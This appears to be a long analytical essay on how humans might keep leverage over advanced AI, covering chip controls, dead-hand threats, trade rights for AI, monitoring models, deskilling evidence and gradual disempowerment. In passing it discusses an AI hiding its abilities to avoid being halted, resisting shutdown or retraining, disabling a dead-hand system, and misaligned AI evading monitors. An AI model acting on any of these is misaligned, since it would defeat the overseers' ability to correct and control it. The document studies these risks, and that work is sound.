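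Governments could control advanced chips to keep AI in check, but the leverage would belong to whoever controlled the chips. Other people would depend on how that group treated them. The group's power would also give AI's owners, or AI itself, a strong reason to find a substitute, as chip makers did when the war in Ukraine cut off much of their neon.

### The power to do damage

If people can harm AI, exchange is no longer their only source of leverage. An AI that does not care about them might keep them as well off as before, but only if

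*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ

If AI is fully independent and *s* = 5, γ would have to exceed 0.2, which means people would need to be able to destroy more than a fifth of everything AI could produce.

A threat of fixed size loses force as the AI economy grows. If people could destroy 30 units of output, that would be 30 percent of an AI economy that produced 100 units but only 3 percent of one that produced 1,000.

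Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to preserve such a threat. Even an off switch that only sometimes worked would make an attack on people risky. People could also build a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They think this would hurt AI much more than people, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. They compare the dead hand system to the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation. They stress that these ideas are only sketches.

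During the Cold War, each side hid its nuclear missiles or put them in submarines because the other had a reason to destroy them first. An AI would likewise have a reason to disable the dead hand, or to stockpile enough chips to survive its use. The threat would also become less believable as people came to rely on AI for food, medicine and power, because they would lose these by carrying it out.

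Even if the threat worked, AI would be cooperating to avoid harm and would do better if people did not exist, so the relationship would not be mutualism. As soon as AI could easily remove the threat, it would have no reason to keep cooperating.

### Promises made early

People might try to secure good terms now, while AI still needs them. But a party whose power is growing cannot easily commit to those terms, because it may later be strong enough to demand better ones. Political scientists use the same idea to explain why a declining country may start a war it would rather have avoided.

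Mohseni models this problem in two periods. After the first, people can either halt the development of more capable AI and keep their current deal, or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when some later division of resources would have left both sides better off. A promise that AI could not break would avoid this waste.

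Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, people halt wastefully in 65 percent of the possible later situations if AI does not care about them at all. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86 percent. At that level, the AI already gives people everything in the first period, when it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow stronger. The figure falls to 43 percent with an alignment of 0.99, and the waste disappears at 0.998.

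A binding promise would have to hold even if the AI later became able to outwit whoever enforced it. People and AI would also have to bargain over the terms, and people would get better terms while they could still halt AI's development. Mohseni therefore advises building the means of commitment early, but the model does not specify their form. People would also have to know when to halt development, and a capable AI that expected to be halted could have reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it was aligned.

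### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal is meant to protect people, and it does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Today, AI systems are property, so an owner can shut down or retrain one whose goals differ from the owner's. An AI capable of resisting would have a reason to do so, and people would then have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

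A treaty against attacking would not help much, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each exchange gives both sides 3 points, after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it would get from a surprise attack. AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so fines and bans could deter them from breaking other laws.

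Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in earlier centuries. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favored peace. But these people could expect to remain useful to one another, which is uncertain for people and AI.

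The calculation also leaves out any preference for getting benefits sooner. Salib and Goldstein write that including one would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. With their numbers, that is true only if the preference is very weak. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth at most 3,000 points, less than the 5,000 from an attack. A 0.1 percent risk at each exchange that people will soon have nothing left to sell has much the same effect.

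In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation requires trade with no fixed end. An AI that could predict when it would stop needing people might foresee an end. Even when trade is worth more than conflict, each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AI is dangerous, because giving something up would signal that people intend to cooperate.

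They concede that the proposal would not work with the most powerful AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and could defeat humans while losing little. Like Smith, they make an exception for a shortage of energy. Otherwise they think comparative advantage could keep trade going for a very long time, and that human help could become more valuable to AI as AI became more capable.

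Mohseni's condition suggests that this is too optimistic. As AI becomes more capable, an hour of human help may indeed become worth more to it, but the land and energy that people use also become worth more. If both values rise at the same rate, AI's capability doesn't affect the outcome, which depends on whether people's help is worth more than the resources they need. Rights to trade could help people use their leverage well while they have it, but would not replace it once it was gone.

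The rights could also help an AI outgrow its reasons to cooperate by letting it spend its earnings on more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore ban AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Enforcing these limits on an increasingly rich and capable AI would run into the same problem as any other early promise.

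### Keeping misaligned AI from spreading

If people had to rely on alignment, it would have to last as developers and AI systems copied and modified existing models. Mohseni supposes that different versions of AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned versions leave a share *x*ₐ to people, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned version with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned versions spread from small beginnings if

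σ*q* < *x*ₐ

Suppose aligned versions leave people 20 percent of resources and misaligned versions leave them nothing. If monitors catch nine in ten misaligned versions and take half of what they have, the average penalty is 45 percent, so misaligned versions end up with less on average than aligned ones. If monitors catch only three in ten, the average penalty is 15 percent, and misaligned versions take over. Sanctions have to be stronger when aligned versions leave people more, because misaligned versions then gain more by leaving nothing.

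Detection gets worse if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, since some of them will be misaligned too. Let *q*₀ be the chance of detection when all the monitors are aligned. There is then a tipping point, and misaligned versions take over if their share of the population is above

1 − *x*ₐ/(σ*q*₀)

With *q*₀ at 0.9, σ at 0.5 and *x*ₐ at 0.2, the tipping point is about 56 percent. The tipping point drops to 20 percent if *q*₀ falls to 0.5. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, though it may be hard to find people or simpler machines that can follow what a very capable AI is doing.

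One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people. It would give away resources while systems that cared less about people kept theirs, so it would control less and less of the total. In the model, if even one system with resources cares too little about people, their share eventually falls to the pre-AI level or below.

These results depend on the assumption that keeping more resources makes an AI spread faster. As long as developers decide which models to copy, they can delete a misaligned one entirely. That makes σ equal to 1, so with *x*ₐ at 0.2 they would need to catch only one in five misaligned models.

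In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) considers having cooperative AI systems band together to police the rest. He points out that this works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined, and that the group might turn against people. To prevent this, he wants to keep the group dependent on people. He doubts that people will have much to offer advanced AI, so the dependence would have to be artificial. Developers could make AI's ability to propagate depend on people, for instance by designing systems that work properly only if people are doing well.

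Hendrycks compares this to coral, which receives up to 90 percent of the organic material made by the algae living inside it. The algae get shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. An AI given an artificial need for people would get nothing comparable in return, and a version without that need could do more. Hendrycks thinks evolutionary pressure may eventually lead AIs around the restriction, so he proposes it mainly as a short-term measure.

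Mohseni's condition for the spread of misaligned AI points to the same weakness. A version that escaped the restriction could keep what it would otherwise have left to people, so it would spread unless sanctions took away more than it gained. Artificial dependence would therefore still need monitors, but it might make their job easier, because checking whether a restriction is still in place is probably simpler than working out what an AI values.

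Hendrycks would give AI systems no rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems survive, but Salib and Goldstein would grant the right to trade as soon as AI systems could use it to their own benefit. Legal protection could weaken sanctions even if it left fines in place. Developers can now delete a misaligned AI. If the law instead allowed monitors to take only half of its resources, monitors would have to catch two in five such systems instead of one in five.

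## How people come to depend on AI

People can withhold their help from an AI, or delete a misaligned one, only if they can manage without it, so depending on AI limits their leverage. They may lose a skill, or never learn it, because AI does the work. They may keep the skill but arrange so much around an AI system that switching it off would do serious harm. Governments and companies may also stop needing people's work and taxes, and so lose a reason to look after them.

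A hospital could have any one of these problems without the others. Its doctors might forget how to read scans. They might still read scans well but be too few to read them all without AI. Or the government might cut the hospital's funding because healthy workers no longer brought in revenue.

### Lost skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics classes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students were in Turkey and formed three groups. One practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional materials such as the textbook. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the AI sessions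 covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grades.

During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had practiced without AI. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, but the safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm.

These students had learned less than their classmates, rather than losing a skill they already had. A beginner who relied on AI throughout training may have no earlier skill to recover, unlike an experienced worker who is out of practice.

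Evidence that experts lose skill after using AI comes mainly from one study of colonoscopy, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It examined records from four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps, growths that can become cancer. The centers switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared how often they found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp.

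| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |

After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in about 3 more patients per 100 with it than without it, but their detection rate had been even higher before it arrived. A hospital that compared only its days with and without AI would therefore credit AI with a gain that might partly reflect doctors getting worse at finding adenomas without it.

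The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have fallen on days with and without AI, even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The rate also fell on AI days, which fits this explanation, though that drop was small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come in. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and the doctors may have hurried to handle the extra procedures.

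A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Among the seven who had done no more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI. After they stopped using AI, it was 36.3 percent, which was no different from the start once the researchers had adjusted for changes in the patients. Among the six experienced doctors, the share barely changed, going from 28.3 percent before AI to 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward.

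Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI made the Polish doctors less attentive, the effect might wear off once they stopped using it. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on AI, since it did not improve their results. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring because unaided detection held up over three years. But doctors' ordinary improvement over that time could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

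*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the studies so far do not establish how large or lasting any harm is. That seems right. The experiment with students is good evidence that careless use of AI can hold back learning. It is uncertain whether a few months of such use can erode an expert's skill, and nobody has studied the effects of 20 years.

### The enrichment paradox

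Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict how far such losses could go. They took the name from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilize the populations of prey and predators. In their model, better AI can likewise leave people less capable.

The model tracks human skill, *H*, and the fraction of tasks people delegate to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1, and AI's capability, *K*, uses the same scale as skill. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

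change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

The first part of the skill equation describes learning, and it contains 1 − *D* because people learn only from the tasks they still do. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing and again when they are close to mastery. The small number ε lets complete beginners start learning. The second part describes forgetting, which is faster the more people delegate. In the delegation equation, people hand over more work when AI is better than they are, and they also copy one another. The other Greek letters set the speed of learning (α), forgetting (β), adoption (γ) and copying (δ).

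With the researchers' standard values, someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of their tasks gains about 0.005 in skill per time step. If they delegate half, they lose about 0.008. As their skill falls, AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill.

Park and colleagues ran this process on 100 simulated people with random variation. When AI's capability was below 0.80, average skill ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90 and 0.05 when it was 0.95. They put the threshold near 0.85, where skill fell most steeply.

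The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation, in which people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated a tenth of their tasks. In the equations alone, a fully skilled society that delegates nothing remains stable until AI's capability reaches 1. Below that level, the outcome depends on people's initial skill and delegation, so a society that started with more skill and less delegation could withstand more capable AI.

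The simulation also tested rules that make people do some of their work without AI. These are the results when AI's capability is 0.9:

| Work that people must do without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues say that 20 percent practice, or one day a week, preserves 92 percent more skill than no rule. That gain is relative to having no rule, and people still end up with less than a third of full skill, well below the 0.5 that the researchers use as their threshold for resilience. Reaching that threshold takes two days of practice a week.

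### Does the model fit the evidence?

Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from four earlier studies, of students, endoscopists, drivers who use GPS and airline pilots. Each estimate uses a single observed decline. For example, the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21 percent in 12 weeks, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 per week. The same formula would have produced a rate for any decline, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. Two of the estimates also don't measure forgetting. Bastani's students had learned less than their classmates. For the pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38 percent failure rate on a task as a 38 percent loss of ability in the average pilot.

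Their largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. They used the spread of the internet as a proxy for delegation. With only three adjustable numbers, the skill equation accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in 102 scores. Simpler curves fitted separately to each country matched the scores slightly better but had 16 or 30 adjustable numbers.

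This simple model fits the scores, but the fit is weak evidence about AI. Curricula and phones also changed over those years, the pandemic began, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show causation. The scores end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The test also left out the delegation equation, which the threshold depends on. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis until long-term studies have tested it.

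Park and colleagues estimate how close real AI is to the threshold by dividing a model's score on each of four tests by the score of human experts and averaging the ratios. GPT-4 gets 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96 in April 2025. The tests cover general knowledge, short programming problems, medical licensing and the bar exam. The researchers call the ratios upper bounds because these tests cover only part of what a job such as a doctor's or lawyer's involves. They also cap each ratio at 1, so an AI that far surpasses experts gets the same score as one that matches them.

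Chess is a counterexample to the delegation equation. Chess programs have been far better than people for about two decades, yet people still learn to play because they enjoy it and because tournaments forbid computer help. The equation leaves out both reasons. It may describe tasks people do only for the result, such as filing taxes, much better than tasks they value for their own sake.

In Park and colleagues' model, people relearn a skill roughly as fast as they lose it. With the standard values, the skill equation gives about 92 time steps for recovery from no skill to half of full skill once AI is removed, with learning speeding up as skill returns. By the same equation, people who delegated everything would take about 100 steps to lose 95 percent of full skill. Yet Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that dependence is almost irreversible, and that a society that delegated for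 a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They give about 2,000 steps for recovery to half of full skill, but elsewhere in the paper they put recovery at 28 to 78 steps. People in the model stay dependent because they keep delegating to an AI that is better than they are.

### Systems that people cannot switch off

People can depend on AI without losing any skill. Suppose 100 clerks used to process a city's benefit claims, and the city now employs 10, who handle the difficult cases while AI does the rest. Those 10 may be more skilled than ever, but if the AI stopped, they could process only a tenth of the claims, and most families would wait months for their money.

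In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Pilots and surgeons still had their skills but could not work because scheduling, records and check-in ran on the crashed computers.

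AI could make such failures larger if many organizations used the same few models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures can then strike many institutions at once. A city whose system failed could borrow clerks from its neighbors, unless their systems had failed too.

This kind of dependence also weakens oversight. Officials who suspected that an AI had begun to misbehave would want strong evidence before shutting it down, because losing it would cause damage, and they might wait too long. Their hesitation would protect the AI even if it did nothing to resist shutdown.

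Software may become hard to run without AI for a less visible reason. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers increasingly approved AI's code without comment. If reviewers keep doing this, even excellent programmers would need time to repair a large program that none of them had written or read closely.

### When institutions stop needing people

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which people lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures need people to create songs, customs and ideas and pass them on.

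Competition would push each organization to replace people wherever AI did the job better or more cheaply. Workers who were easy to replace could no longer win better treatment by threatening to leave. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to everyone else, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Losing influence in one area would therefore make it harder for people to resist losing it elsewhere, and each step could look sensible to whoever took it.

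*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a version of gradual disempowerment by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) in which the loss of skill is central. People delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are. Their abilities then fade, which makes it harder for them to resist and eventually impossible to reverse course. If this is right, a society that let its skills fade would also lose some political power.

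Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in 2025, which they called the intelligence curse. They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments than their wealth would suggest. A ruler who lives on oil revenue can pay the army and police without taxing the public much, and so has less reason to provide good schools or tolerate criticism. Drago and Laine fear that AI would give governments and companies income that does not depend on ordinary people.

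Schooling shows how the incentive works. If a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $300,000 in taxes on that person's earnings, it gains $200,000, whether or not its leaders care about children. If AI does all the work and the adult earns nothing, the government loses the whole $100,000. It then has no financial reason to pay for schooling, though it may still do so because voters demand it or its leaders care.

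### Votes, laws and oil

People who contribute nothing to production can still vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, and politicians work hard to win their support. This is good evidence that political power can outlast economic usefulness. But most younger voters have reason to identify with retired people, because they have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. The owners of AI would have no such reason to identify with people who lived on public money, so the precedent is imperfect.

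Laws can also protect people whom nobody needs. Courts uphold the property rights of children and of people too ill to work. But a law works only if officials enforce it, and for now officials are people with consciences and families. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Future leaders with machines as police and soldiers might not have to worry about refusal. It would then matter a great deal whether the machines obeyed the law or only whoever gave the orders.

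Some countries have escaped the resource curse. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. Botswana grew rich on diamonds and held regular elections, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Researchers also disagree about whether the curse exists. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic.

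These cases weaken the claim that easy revenue must corrupt a government. Norway had strong democratic institutions long before it had oil, which suggests that it matters which comes first, and several of the countries that lead in AI are established democracies. But Norway and Botswana still rely on human officials, soldiers, teachers and taxpayers, as do even the most oil-dependent monarchies. No country has yet tested whether a government that didn't need people would stay accountable to them.

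Unlike oil, AI can help citizens understand a budget, organize a campaign or challenge an official in court. Whether this offsets the danger depends largely on who has access to good AI and whether it works for its users or for the government.

### Needing one another less

AI might also reduce how much people need each other. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, the text of a short talk, argues that the largest effects will come from superintelligent tools that "serve human interests too well". The speaker presents the talk as a speculative story for a general audience and does not expect AI to threaten human survival.

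When a new parent asks a neighbor for advice and later watches the neighbor's children in return, both have a reason to stay on good terms. If an AI gives better advice at any hour, the parent is right to prefer it, and so is everyone else on the street. They may all end up better informed but with fewer people to call on in an emergency.

The same could happen on a larger scale. Employers put up with workers' demands, and cities tolerate newcomers, partly because they need the work those people do. The worry is plausible, but people have other reasons to care about one another. Insurance, public pensions and supermarkets have already replaced much of what families and neighbors once did, and people still want friends. The worry is most plausible for dealings between strangers, who often have little connection beyond being useful to each other.

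### Who feeds on whom

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* tries to measure the direction of dependence between a person and an AI from the flow of information between them. In its simulation, a user can learn about a task by asking a chatbot or by studying the surroundings, and learns by trial and error how to ask the chatbot. The user, the chatbot and the surroundings each have only two possible states. For example, the user either knows the task well or does not.

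The main measure is transfer entropy, which is how much one party's past behavior improves predictions of what the other will do next, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own past. In one simulation, the user's behavior greatly improved predictions of the machine's, but the machine's barely improved predictions of the user's. The researchers describe this one-way flow of information as parasitic.

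They had chosen settings that produce this result, giving the machine's influence on the user a weight of only 0.1 and making the machine depend strongly on its own previous state. The simulation therefore shows that the measure can detect a one-way flow when there is one, but not whether real chatbots produce one.

A one-way flow of information also isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who dictates a letter gives information and gets little back, yet may be glad of the help. A parasite leaves its host worse off, and the simulation can't show this because it doesn't compare the user with someone who has no chatbot. Since this machine hardly affects the user, the result looks closer to commensalism, in which one side (here, the machine) benefits and the other is unaffected.

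The method could still be useful with real data. A study could record people's conversations with an AI for several months, calculate which way information flowed, and test the same people without AI at the beginning and end. If those who mostly gave information also lost the most skill, transfer entropy could serve as an early warning of skill loss. The researchers plan user studies to calibrate the model.

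### What keeps dependence reversible

Handing work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They note that people who delegate may still have the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

How quickly a country can rebuild a skill depends largely on how many experts remain to teach it. Suppose a country needs 10,000 specialists and each one can train two more every five years, so their number triples. If 1,000 are still practicing when AI becomes unavailable, the country needs just over ten years to rebuild. If only 100 are left, it needs just over twenty. If none are left, people have to relearn the work from books and recordings, which could take far longer. A small group of practicing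 experts is therefore worth much more than its share of current output suggests.

Practicing without AI leads to worse results when AI does the job better. In trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI helped doctors find adenomas in about 8 more patients per 100. If doctors worked without it one day in five, they would miss an adenoma in one or two more patients per 100 seen that week. Hospitals could avoid most of this harm by having doctors practice on recorded procedures, or by letting AI check each recording after the doctor had finished. In aviation, where simulators are common, the US regulator already recommends more manual flying when the workload is low.

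Employers also need to test people without AI, because that is the only way to find out when their skills are fading. The Polish centers discovered their decline because they switched the AI off on some days. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, sets out training for doctors before and after they adopt AI, to keep them competent.

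An AI system is easier to switch off if its owner keeps a tested substitute, such as a second AI from another supplier, simpler software, or a manual procedure with enough staff to run it. A written plan is not enough. A benefits office could work without its AI for one day each year to find out how many claims it can handle and which ones it has to process first. A second AI would protect the office if one supplier failed, but people would still depend on AI in general as much as before.

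Institutional dependence on AI is probably the hardest kind to reverse, because people who had lost their influence would need influence to win it back. A surgeon whose skills have faded can start practicing them again, but citizens whose government no longer needs their work and taxes cannot change that by trying harder. They would have to rely on powers that do not depend on their usefulness, such as votes, courts and ownership, and these are easiest to strengthen while governments still need people.

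## Whether people could live off an AI economy that does not need them

Even if AI could run its mines, factories and power plants without human help, votes, courts and property could continue to support people. People might live very well on what AI produced, much as the Amazonian frogs benefit from the Brazil nut tree. This would be commensalism only if it did not harm AI. How long it lasted would depend on what kept AI from ending it.

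### What a harmless guest could live on

As commensals, people could live only on things AI had no use for, such as swampy land or equipment it would have thrown away. Most land would not qualify, because AI could use it too. If people grow wheat on a hectare where AI would otherwise have put solar panels, AI loses the electricity and those people are parasites by definition, however small the loss. We can infer little from this about how long the arrangement would last, since many parasites live for years in hosts that barely suffer.

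Commensals could also live on resources AI had no use for yet. A village might farm a valley for 200 years before AI's factories reached it. The villagers would then become parasites, even if they kept farming exactly as before.

AI would lose nothing by sharing knowledge that it published as a by-product. This free knowledge would let people live as well as before on fewer resources, but they would still need some. For example, people with a free design for a lithium battery would still need lithium to build it.

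Small gains and losses to AI could also cancel out. If supporting people used a millionth of AI's output, and AI learned something worth as much by studying them, people would be commensals because AI would neither gain nor lose overall.

If AI cared about people, the relationship would be what Mohseni calls a care mutualism. The wheat would still take up land that could hold solar panels, but AI would get something it valued in return.

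Machines could use most of the resources people need, so something would have to keep AI from taking them. People might own those resources under laws that AI obeyed, or AI might care about people. AI might also have no interest in the places where people live, or people might need so few resources that even a little goodwill from AI would be enough.

### Retirement under a shared law

When Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, most wanted weak, short-lived ones that were easy to kill. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that people should worry less about robots' abilities and values and more about whether robots and people accept the same law.

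Hanson compares the distant future to a country chosen for retirement. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care about low prices, good company and whether anyone will rob them. They don't need to share the local population's values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, people could likewise live on income from their property, in what he calls "a comfortable if not central place".

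The best reason to think such a law would last is that robots would need it too. For Hanson, this requires that robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. If a court let one robot seize a pensioner's shares, every other robot with shares would have reason to worry. In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that people and robots live intermingled, under institutions that make as few formal distinctions between them as possible, so that many alliances would include both.

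Hanson also thinks that modest savings today could support many descendants, provided property rights stay secure. $10,000 growing at 10 percent a year above inflation would reach about $1.2 million in 50 years. He concedes that richer robots might outbid people for scarce things such as sea views, but farmland and energy are scarce too, so the problem is more serious than his example suggests. If the economy and the price of land grew a thousandfold while people's savings grew a hundredfold, people could buy far more machine-made goods than before but only a tenth as much land.

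*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people's share of wealth would shrink. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without any violence. Most growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railroads. Industrialists often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so landowners could not easily invest in everything that was growing. Managers also knew more about their companies than investors did, and AI managers would have a much larger information advantage.

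Even small losses of wealth to newcomers compound. The table shows what share of all capital the original owners would keep if newcomers took a fixed percentage in each round of investment.

| Newcomers' take in each round | Original owners' share after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically nothing |

The essay estimates that newcomers probably take more than half today, and expects the rounds to get shorter as growth speeds up. But a falling share need not mean poverty. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the original owners' share fell to 1 percent, they would be ten times as rich. The essay expects people to live better than they do now for decades or even centuries, while losing control of the economy.

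The history of the aristocracy is also more mixed than the essay suggests. The Grosvenor family is among the richest in Britain and still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London, where the new economy created demand for building land. But many owners of ordinary farmland did badly in the late 1800s, when railroads and steamships brought cheap grain from America. People who want to live on their property in an AI economy would therefore do best to own something in demand, though AI would also have the most reason to take that kind of property.

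Wealth can pass to AI systems only if they can own things. While the law treats AI as property, new fortunes go to other people. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* therefore recommends preventing the rise of independent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Yet in Hanson's scenario, robots respect property partly because they own some. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AI systems, an idea *Consider granting AIs freedom* also discusses. These rights would give AI systems an interest in preserving the law, but also a way to become richer than human owners.

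Retirement also works only for people with a pension. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that if AI did all the work, including starting companies, everyone's capital would grow at the same rate and today's inequality would become permanent. Anyone who started with nothing would still have nothing, unless a government or a relative gave them a share.

Mohseni objects that someone has to enforce a law that protects people who have no leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the protection depends on whether that AI cares about people. If the law is built into the AI, it is a form of alignment. Hanson could reply that courts enforce pensions without caring about pensioners, which is true where pensioners belong to the same legal community as everyone else. But a legal system can work well for its members and still exclude people whose exclusion threatens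 none of them. American courts, for example, reliably protected settlers' property from one another while the government took land from Native Americans.

### Mother and baby

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, hopes for AI that cares about people. According to *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026), he sees almost no cases in nature or history of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones for long. He wants AI to relate to people as a mother does to her baby, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that he has called for giving AI "maternal instincts". In October he said people should make AI systems "really care about us", and otherwise "we're toast" (Landymore, 2026, *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*).

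A mother gets up at night to feed her baby, even though the baby cannot pay her, threaten her or take her to court. If AI cared about people in this way, its care would not fade when they stopped being useful. AI would also have a reason to help when helping took a lot of resources, and to look for problems people had not noticed.

Mothers came to care about babies through natural selection, because those who neglected their young left fewer descendants. AI has no such history, so developers would have to train it to care, and they cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded. Even evolved care has limits, since mothers in many species abandon or eat some of their young when food is short. The comparison therefore describes the goal well but gives developers little help in reaching it.

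A good mother spends years preparing her children to live without her. People in the care of a far more capable AI might instead stay like three-year-olds, with the AI deciding what they eat and when they go to bed, even if its decisions were usually right. An AI that cared about people's welfare as they understand it would presumably value their independence too, so developers would have to aim to give AI respect for people as much as affection for them.

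Hinton's views about AI complicate the comparison. He believes that today's AI systems are conscious, a highly disputed claim, and Landymore reports that he thinks it hypocritical to give them fewer rights than people. He also says that humanity is finished if a superintelligent AI's concern for itself outweighs its protection of people, according to Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026). If AI systems are conscious, designing them to put our welfare above their own requires a moral defense, whereas human mothers at least have interests that other people respect.

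Hinton does not rely on care alone. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he recently joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

### Left alone, like plankton

People occasionally kill jellyfish, but mostly they swim somewhere else. They hardly think about plankton at all. Powerful creatures often leave weaker ones alone because a fight costs more than going around them or because they want different things. Greater capability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also easier for it to avoid them, so capability alone does not settle which it would do. (Honeybees are sometimes another hopeful example, but people protect them for their honey and because they pollinate crops. An AI that needed nothing from people would have no such reason.)

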